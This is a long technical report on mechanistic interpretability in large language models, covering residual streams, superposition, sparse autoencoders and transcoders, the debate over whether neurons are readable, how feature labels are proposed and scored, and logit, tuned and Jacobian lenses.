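# Labelling, tracing and steering the flow of information inside large language models

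## What it would mean to see a model's thinking

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next, one piece at a time. Its developers write the training procedure, which then produces the model's abilities. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers can train a model without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and they almost always do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms after training.

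The field's most ambitious aim is something like watching a model think. A researcher would divide the model's internal activity into parts, describe what each part represents, trace how the parts affect one another, and change a part to see whether the output changes as expected. "Thinking" here means the intermediate contents and steps that cause the output. None of the methods described below settles whether any experience accompanies them.

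### One prompt, from tokens to scores

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". A person would need two steps to reach that answer, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

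The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, turns each token into a list of numbers of fixed length. Each token position then has its own running list, the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to the numbers in it. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

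Each layer works in two stages. Attention moves information between positions. At any given position an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, transforms the activations found there, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works within a single position. It compares the activation with a large set of learned patterns, passes each match score through a non-linear function, and adds one output vector per pattern in proportion to the result. Those individual results are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set this out in two lines, here without the normalisation steps:

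- x_mid = x + Attention(x and the earlier positions)
- x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the activation at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the Dallas prompt, the final position belongs to the token "is", which contains no hint of Texas. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with all its layers removed, which can predict only from the present token and so learns little more than common word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". That model could do nothing useful with our prompt, because it would have only "is" to predict from. Any information from earlier tokens that helps a full model predict "Austin" has to reach the final position through attention.

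Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final scores equal a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. This helps trace an answer back to its causes, but the terms measure only direct contributions. A head may add to the score for "Austin" because of something an MLP computed ten layers earlier, and the sum doesn't show that dependence.

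### Why the numbers carry no names

Anyone who runs the model can record all of these numbers, but nothing in the list indicates what any of them stands for. In theory, one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. The 417th number in an activation therefore has no special meaning by itself. If anything carries meaning, it is a direction, a particular proportion among all the numbers.

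Real models depart a little from the theory, because some of their coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from this finding and tentatively attributes it to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. But knowing that a coordinate stands out doesn't tell us what it represents.

Neurons look more promising, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which makes training more likely to align meanings with individual neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, though some researchers think neurons are more readable than this suggests. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads can also be polysemantic. The residual stream is crowded too. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times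 as many neurons come before the stream as it has dimensions, and the same number come after.

### How security engineers track information

Software engineers face a related problem and handle it much better. To find out whether a program can leak a password, for example, they can use dynamic taint analysis, which tags data and follows the tags while the program runs. *HardTaint* (2024) lists its ingredients: sources, where the data of interest enter; sinks, where the analyst checks for tags; and propagation rules, which pass tags from an instruction's inputs to its outputs. *Cipherfix* (2022) explains that a shadow memory holds the tag for each memory location and register. When an operation combines tagged values, another rule combines their tags, so a function's return value in an example from *Extracting Clean Performance Models from Tainted Programs* (2020) carries three tags at once.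 The core rule can be exact, as in *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (2026), where a destination is tainted if and only if at least one source is.

In a transformer, softmax gives every earlier position a weight above zero, so after a single attention layer the final position depends on every token in the prompt. Under that rule, all later values there would carry the tags "Fact", "capital", "Dallas" and the rest. Security engineers call marking too much data overtainting. A researcher needs to know how much "Dallas" mattered to a value compared with "capital".

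Tagging the information is harder than tracing its routes. An engineer knows where the password enters because she marked it, but nobody marked "Texas", which is not in the input. The network computes it somewhere between the prompt and the answer, in a form it learned during training, so the researcher has to discover both that it exists and where it goes.

One complication from security does carry over to language models. *HardTaint* distinguishes explicit flows, in which a value passes from one place to another, from implicit flows, in which a tainted value controls which branch of the program runs. An attention head similarly uses separable computations to determine which position it copies from and what it copies. Tracing only the copied content doesn't explain why the head attended to "Dallas".

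Researchers therefore estimate routes, and their estimates depend on the measure they choose. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) draws the flow through a model as a diagram whose streams divide according to the size of the vector each component adds. This is a reasonable first guess, but a large vector may point in a direction that no later component uses, and the diagram would still show a broad stream.

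### Units, features and labels

A unit is any part of the network to which someone attaches a label: a neuron, a direction, or a group of these. A feature is a direction in activation space that is taken to stand for one concept or function, but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and were not fully satisfied with any. The first, "any function of the input", allows arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "a property that humans understand", excludes anything a protein-folding network may have learned that chemists have not discovered. They loosely settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

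In this picture, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

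Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a single number h stores two features that are each either on or off. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are on, because they then cancel. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance of each. For features that are on one time in a hundred, that is about 99%. A linear readout explains at most half of the variance, however rare the features are. So overlap causes little error when features are rare and the readout is non-linear, but a linear test can miss a feature that is present.

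Small trained networks do find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features and two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

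A polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features do not overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

A label describes in words what a unit responds to or what it causes. Lindsey and colleagues write their labels after looking at passages of text on which a feature is active, and they describe these labels as very rough. In the Dallas example, they label one group of features "Texas", for its content, and another "say a capital", for its effect on the output. A label is best read as a hypothesis, since it can be wrong in ways that a handful of examples will not reveal. A lay history of the field on Astral Codex Ten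 describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could turn out to be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is part of the computation, because each written token becomes input for the next. It is also the part that anyone can read without special tools. But every one of its tokens comes out of a pass through all the layers, and most of what happens in that pass never reaches the page. (Whether written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide is a question for the discussion of audits.)

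"Texas" is one example of unwritten content. Another comes from a rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They could change the final word by editing these features, but only at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a third case, in which a model was told to count to five and introspect deeply. The model counted to five, while a readout of its intermediate layers gave the words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the instruction nor the reply.

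### Five requirements

A researcher who claims to see thought of this kind needs a standard of evidence. Sharkey and colleagues say we understand a network's decision-making if knowing the mechanism lets us predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" up to "the account predicts what happens in cases it was not fitted to". This report's own standard, given below, borrows from both but applies to a whole map of a model's reasoning, whereas the six levels mostly concern the evidence for particular features.

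1. The units cover the computation, and little of what produces the output falls outside them.
2. Each label predicts when its unit is active and what the unit does.
3. The links between units are causal.
4. The reading stays workable over long tasks.
5. Edits to a unit have the effect that its label predicts.

The strongest evidence from the Dallas case concerns causal links. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that to tell whether the model reasons in two steps or has memorised the answer, one must know which features activate which, not just that the "Texas" and "Austin" features are both active. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" had the opposite effect. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers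 later found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one network.

Editing the features also changed the answer as intended. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Texas" and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels before measuring any effects, so the result counts as a prediction. Some replacements that were not U.S. states had to be activated more strongly. Edits can also do more than their labels suggest. Brunello and colleagues asked a model to reverse the digits of 13843234, and it answered 43234381, swapping the 8 and the last 3. Inserting the representation of "8" at the right moment corrected the order, but the model then added an extra 3 at the end.

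Coverage is much weaker. The Dallas diagram describes a replacement model built from 30 million features, with error terms wherever it differs from the original. The diagram takes the attention patterns as given, so it leaves out how they are computed, which is the part that resembles an implicit flow. There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

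The diagram accounts for one token of one prompt, and researchers had to prune it and group its parts by hand. A thousand-token answer would need a thousand such diagrams, plus an explanation of how they connect. Explaining long tasks may be the hardest of the five requirements to meet, because a better set of features would not remove this work.

To build such a map, researchers first split the network into units and label them. They then read the internal state at a given moment, either as single words or as whole sentences. Next, they trace the parts that produce one word, and then do the same across the many words of a longer piece of reasoning. They use steering and swapping to test whether the parts do what their labels predict, and they also check whether the map is true of the original model. Another approach avoids much of this work by training models whose parts have labels from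 the start. Auditors and investigators already use readings of models' internal states, though the readings are imperfect.

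## Splitting the network into parts and labelling them

The Dallas diagram contains a group of units labelled "Texas". Someone had to decide how to split the network into units before labelling them. If the units are badly chosen, their labels will be confusing, however carefully they are worded.

The option that takes the least work is to use the parts the network already has, because the researcher doesn't have to train anything. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant in some models, so this split leaves out none of the layer's output. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all.

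The usual objection is that many neurons are polysemantic. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. The neuron is active for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the interpretation that became standard, which is that cats and cars share no underlying feature, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron just happened to respond to both. If "Texas" shared a neuron with violins in the same way, suppressing that neuron would disturb both, and its activity on a new prompt wouldn't reveal which of them was present.

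Attention heads are larger and far fewer, but a single head can also do several jobs, and several heads can share one job. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) treats a group of heads in GPT-2 Small as the unit. Where these heads attend depends mostly on position rather than content, so the denominator in their softmax stays close to its average. Measuring that average on one calibration text and treating it as a constant reduces the heads' combined effect to a weighted sum over the surrounding words. The paper uses this sum to find first-layer neurons that depend on interpretable properties of the context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method doesn't work for heads whose attention depends strongly on content, such as those that attend to a particular name.

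### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features in superposition, none of its ready-made parts will match them, and the researcher has to learn the units from data. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of m directions for an activation x with n numbers, where m is usually much larger than n. It computes a strength for every feature and then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

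- f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)
- x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each row of W_enc is a direction to compare with the activation. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which is how a feature stays off. The vectors b and c are learned offsets, and dᵢ, which has length one, is the direction that stands for feature i. To train the autoencoder, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of text, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss:

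- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The squared term measures the error between the sum of features and the original activation. The other term penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every activation from a dense mixture of directions that mean nothing individually. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making every f very small and every d very large.

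The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength a, and its direction is already in the dictionary. If the autoencoder assigns it strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the autoencoder assigns 2.8 to a feature of strength 3 and 0 to a feature of strength 0.15. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features. One variant, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of features across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

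The sparsity penalty also encourages merging features that occur together. Suppose every activation about Texas contains a "U.S. state" direction and a "Texas" direction, each at strength 1 and at right angles to the other. With two separate features, the penalty is 2λ. One merged direction, halfway between them, rebuilds the same activation at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged direction, and the "U.S. state" feature stays off whenever the state is Texas. Researchers call this absorption. It is hard to notice because the label "U.S. state" fits every passage on which the feature is active. The error shows only when someone checks passages about states for which the feature is inactive.

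A dictionary of single directions may also be the wrong shape for some contents. In an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability startup Goodfire describes vision models in which "rabbit" occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A sparse autoencoder would have to break such a region into several features, and nothing in the loss requires it to break the region in the same place each time. (Dictionaries trained on the same activations do disagree with one another, which is a matter for the discussion of whether the map is true.)

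### Transcoders and what they cost

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how a layer got from "Dallas" to "Texas". If a researcher trains one dictionary on an MLP's input and another on its output, the effect of an input feature on an output feature still passes through thousands of neurons and depends on everything else in the input activation.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a dictionary. It reads what the layer reads and learns to produce what the layer produces:

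- f = ReLU(W_enc x_mid + c)
- ŷ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m
- loss = ‖MLP(x_mid) − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Changing the target is the only substantial difference, but it makes connections between features much easier to calculate. Each feature now has one direction that triggers it and another that it writes. To find how strongly one feature feeds another in a later layer at the same position, a researcher multiplies the first feature's output direction by the second's trigger direction, number by number, and adds up the results. That total depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The prompt determines how active the first feature is and, through the normalisation steps, the scale of its effect on the second.

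The drawback of a transcoder is that the researcher studies a copy of the MLP. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's outputs on ordinary text, but it may compute them differently or fail to match them on unusual text. A sparse autoencoder can also misdescribe an activation, but it isn't meant to show how the layer computed it.

Cross-layer transcoders address a problem of length. A model may go on reinforcing "Texas" through ten successive layers, and ten separate transcoders would show this as a chain of ten features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ then adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

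- ŷ_ℓ = b_ℓ + the sum of f_{k,i} d_{k→ℓ,i} over all features i in all layers k ≤ ℓ

The loss is the sum of the errors at all layers plus a penalty for active features. One "Texas" feature can now replace the chain, which shortens the diagram. The Dallas diagram uses a dictionary of this kind.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate output direction for every later layer, so with L layers and equally large dictionaries, the transcoder has (L + 3)/4 times as many numbers to train as a set of ordinary transcoders. The following table shows this for a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per activation, assuming 65,536 features per layer and ignoring the offsets.

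| Unit | Units in the whole model | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4,096 | none |
| Neurons | 1.6 million | none |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 4.2 million | 43 billion |
| Transcoder features | 4.2 million | 43 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder features | 4.2 million | 719 billion |

The model has about 32 billion parameters. Even the ordinary dictionaries are larger than that, and the cross-layer version is more than twenty times the model's size. The layers of the cross-layer version also have to be trained together, because each one's output depends on features from the layers before it. Separate transcoders can be trained one at a time on any available machine.

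Most researchers therefore download dictionaries. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. By June 2026, Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse features and their labels, listed many newer dictionaries. They include autoencoders by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the smaller Olmo 3 model, autoencoders by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and Alibaba's Qwen Scope. The site's transcoders include a set by Hanna and Piotrowski for Circuit Tracer, a tool for drawing attribution graphs. Chanin's Gemma 4 autoencoders are the closest thing to a successor to Gemma Scope 2, though they are one researcher's work. All of these models have public weights. Outsiders cannot train a dictionary for a closed model because they cannot record its activations.

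### The case for going back to neurons

All this effort is based on the belief that neurons are too tangled to read. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged that belief in a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

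Cammarata writes that a neuron might respond to several things because of superposition, where unrelated things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, or because of generalisation, where the things are alike for the network's purposes. He used to favour superposition, but now attributes most of these apparently unrelated responses to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

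Cammarata reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that foxes' faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it strongly, and that rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. These examples support his reading better than the V shape shared by cats and cars would alone, because "cat or car" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table. But they don't show that the neuron detects only V shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

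Two of his experiments bear on which explanation is right. DeepTech深科技 describes one in which he cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks pack unrelated features together when space is short, they should do so in a layer this small. Instead, neurons that had detected curves at particular angles gave way to neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings. He also compared InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt, a more modern design of similar size trained on the same data, and found about 99% of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer fairly clear. So some of the tangle in the original example may be due to an old architecture. Both results come from vision networks, however, and may not hold for language models, which have to store far more rare facts than image classifiers do.

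Looking for a common theme until one turns up is also risky, because a clever reader can find one in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* explains Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, whose common theme is that Italy makes all of them. The example is meant to be encouraging, but it also illustrates the risk. Italy makes pasta and spectacles too, and unless the neuron responds to those, the theme fits only the five examples. Cammarata's better cases pass this kind of check. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses. When decoded, the strings gave words containing "pr".

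### What the percentages measure

The most widely shared figures were 1.7% and 90%. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL (about 5,200) by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He says results are similar for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

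These numbers come from different networks and measure different things. A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron multiplies two match scores, so its output can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and each end can have its own meaning. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two ends of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a main job at both ends, and those two jobs might be unrelated. HeadTopics notes that the percentages also depend on the chosen thresholds.

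A fairer comparison keeps the network fixed. The Hindustan Times article reports that Cammarata now finds just one main meaning for about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL. Chance alone would move that figure by about four percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the rise from 1.7%. The network hasn't changed since 2023, but the tools and the standard of success both have, and nobody has published a measurement that separates their effects. DeepTech深科技 and Mowshowitz both warn against treating the figures as directly comparable.

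Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the standard itself. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his view that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. His more basic worry is that labels for individual neurons could miss what neurons represent together. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and even if we knew the correct main meaning of every neuron, we wouldn't know what any of those pairs represents.

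Others were harsher. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because Hilton's covers the whole computation, while Cammarata's is the share of neurons with a recognisable main job. Cammarata himself calls the claim a working hypothesis and accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. The essay has not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and a technical paper on the language-model results is still to come.

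There is good evidence that superposition occurs somewhere in language models. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models represent tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions. Every token had a vector, the vectors overlapped, and the overlap shrank in inverse proportion to the model's width, as superposition theory predicts. But this result concerns token vectors at the model's output, whereas Cammarata's audits concern neurons in the MLPs, which could be fairly tidy even if the residual stream is crowded.

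The rotated features described earlier can make a neuron appear to respond to several unrelated things without any superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that features the network represents non-linearly can do the same. More importantly here, superposition could be present even if most neurons have a clear main role, because a rare feature could exist only as a faint pattern across hundreds of them.

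*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful support for choosing neurons as units in practice. It found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and it introduced a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. Researchers adopted dictionaries partly because they expected neurons to give unmanageably large diagrams, so this result removes one of the main reasons for training a dictionary. It doesn't show whether the neurons in those diagrams are as easy to label as dictionary features.

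Balsam, Cammarata's colleague at Goodfire, expects researchers to end up with different tools for different parts of the network. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, and would use small subspaces for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention. Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original matrix, with only a few of them mattering for any given input. When they do add up, the resulting map describes the network's own weights and needs no replacement model. The pieces are hard to find because a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and training has to learn both the pieces and which of them matter on each input.

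At present it makes sense to start with neurons when studying MLPs, since they need no extra training and introduce no approximation error. A dictionary becomes useful when the neurons that matter are too many or too hard to describe. Neurons don't help with the residual stream, where a dictionary is still the usual choice. A researcher who already knows which property to look for can train a probe instead, and may need neither neurons nor a dictionary.

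### Proposing a label

Millions of units are too many for people to label by hand, so a language model does most of the labelling. In the basic procedure, a program runs the network over a large sample of text and records where a unit is active. It then prompts a second model with some of those passages, with the active tokens marked, and uses that model's description of what they have in common as the label.

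The examples limit what the label can contain. Neuronpedia's page for one feature in the middle of Qwen3-32B draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. If a feature is active once in a million tokens, the labelling model will get about two examples. The label on that page, written by Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is "Shawn, Dawn, Darren, dopamine". This list summarises the evidence, but someone still has to propose what the words have in common. Three are first names, and three begin with D. The link might be spelling, sound, or names with "dopamine" as a stray example, and the feature would behave differently on the next passage in each case.

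Another problem with taking only the strongest examples is that they may all belong to a unit's main meaning, while its other meanings appear only at middling strength. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods which explain a neuron in a single pass struggle when it responds to several concepts, and they propose having several AI agents work on the explanation. Cammarata also uses agents. According to DeepTech深科技, they look at a neuron's activations, form a hypothesis, inspect the neuron's connections and search for counterexamples. The connections help because knowing that a neuron takes its input from units for "iy" and "diy" makes it easier to understand than a list of passages alone would.

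### Scoring a label

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote explanations for GPT-2 neurons, and the researchers tested how well each explanation predicted its neuron's activations. In a simpler version, a model reads the label and some unseen passages, then predicts which passages will activate the unit.

Suppose a feature is active on mentions of any deadline, but its strongest activations come from passages about tax returns. The labelling model receives those passages and writes "deadlines for filing taxes". A scoring model then applies the label to 10,000 new passages.

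| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Label predicts active | 45 | 5 |
| Label predicts inactive | 155 | 9,795 |

Precision is the share of the label's positive predictions that are correct, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of the feature's activity that the label predicts, here 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. The label is correct for 98.4% of all passages, but this is not a useful measure of its quality because a label reading "never active" would be correct for 98%.

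Testing a label only on the passages that activate a unit most strongly can make the label look more accurate than it is. Suppose that, of the 200 active passages, the label correctly predicts 38 of the 40 with the strongest activations but only 7 of the other 160. Its recall is 95% on the strongest passages and about 4% on the rest. A fair test therefore has to include passages from the whole range of the unit's activity.

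Poor recall is the more serious failure for someone reading a map, because she sees that the feature is active and relies on its label to tell what the model is representing. If she trusts the label, she will conclude that it is a tax deadline, and she will be right in 45 cases out of 200. The map does not distinguish these from the other 155, which might involve a visa application or a school essay.

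This distinction helps in judging Cammarata's own tests, which DeepTech深科技 describes. One agent wrote a detailed explanation of a neuron. A second agent, without access to the neuron's weights or activations, used the explanation to write passages meant to activate it. Some of these passages activated the neuron more strongly than any real passage in a collection of more than ten billion tokens. In a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents also wrote near-misses, which were close in meaning but should leave the neuron inactive. Among the explanations that could be assessed, 76% of the passages meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near-misses.

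That is a demanding test of precision, and the low rate on near-misses suggests that the labels are specific. But it barely tests recall. An agent given "deadlines for filing taxes" would write about tax returns, the feature would respond, and the test would miss that it also responds to visa applications. As DeepTech深科技 notes, a label can predict many new examples accurately and still miss some of what the neuron does. So the 76% doesn't resolve Nanda's objection that a main meaning may not be a complete one. Resolving it would require drawing passages at random from everything that activates each neuron, even weakly, and counting how many the label covers.

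A label can do well on both measures without describing anything the network learned, because random networks can also yield convincing labels. This problem is discussed with the tests of the whole map.

### Triggers and effects

The deadline example concerned only what activates the feature. A unit can also be labelled by what it causes, as in "say a capital", and this may have little to do with what activates it. For example, a unit might be active on an opening quotation mark and make the word "I" more likely. "Quotation mark" and "say 'I'" would both be correct labels, but a researcher would need the second to predict the effect of suppressing the unit.

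A unit's effects require different evidence. The quickest way to estimate them is to compare the unit's output direction dᵢ with the unembedding matrix. If u_t is the row of that matrix for token t, the unit directly adds about fᵢ(u_t · dᵢ) to that token's score, ignoring the final normalisation. Listing the tokens with the largest values often gives a readable label for units in late layers, but it works less well in early layers, where a unit acts mainly through other units. Changing the unit and observing what happens is more reliable.

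Effect labels also need a different scoring method from trigger labels. An effect label should predict which outputs become more or less likely after someone strengthens or ablates the unit, and passages where the unit is active cannot test that prediction. A label can describe a unit's trigger with perfect precision and recall without predicting its effect.

In an essay passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, Cammarata says he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", but now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. On this view, a neuron often opens or closes a region of the network. If he is right, a label based only on the passages that activate a neuron will often describe when the neuron opens a region but not what that region does.

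*Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports a small exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B that points the same way. The experiment intervenes directly on raw MLP neurons, without a dictionary, and chooses candidates by multiplying a change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that neuron. This found useful candidates but overestimated the effect of larger changes, because normalisation and later layers altered the result. The interventions often produced labels that described roles, such as selecting the answer or suppressing generic tokens. A search for common themes in text would be unlikely to produce these labels, since a neuron that suppresses generic tokens may be active on passages with no subject in common. The experiment covers only one model and a few families of prompts.

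## Reading the internal state as single words

Researchers have to find a label for each neuron or dictionary feature. A lens avoids that step by using the tokens in the model's vocabulary as labels. Each token has a direction, its row in the unembedding matrix W_U. The lens compares an activation from the middle of the network with these directions and ranks the tokens by how well they match. If this worked perfectly on the Dallas prompt, a lens applied at "is" halfway through the model would rank "Texas" near the top.

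### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The oldest version is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's last two operations, the final normalisation and the unembedding, to an earlier activation h_ℓ, as if the layers in between did not exist:

- logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This might work because layers only add to the residual stream, so part of what layer 30 contains may survive unchanged to the end. But it assumes that early layers use the same directions for the same contents as the last layer does. Training doesn't require this, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* calls the assumption faulty.

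The tuned lens tries to correct for the mismatch. It learns a matrix and a constant offset for each layer, which are trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two methods in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a prompt on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to get from Mars to the answer "red". They number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards but ranked "Mars" lower.

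The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does, but seeing the answer early is of little use to someone looking for an intermediate step. In the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from its offset, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

The same paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures what a small change to an activation does to the model's later output. Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers carry the change forward, and the final-layer activation at each position t′, from t onwards, shifts by approximately:

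- shift at t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of slopes. Each entry is how much one number in the final activation changes per unit change in one number in the earlier activation.

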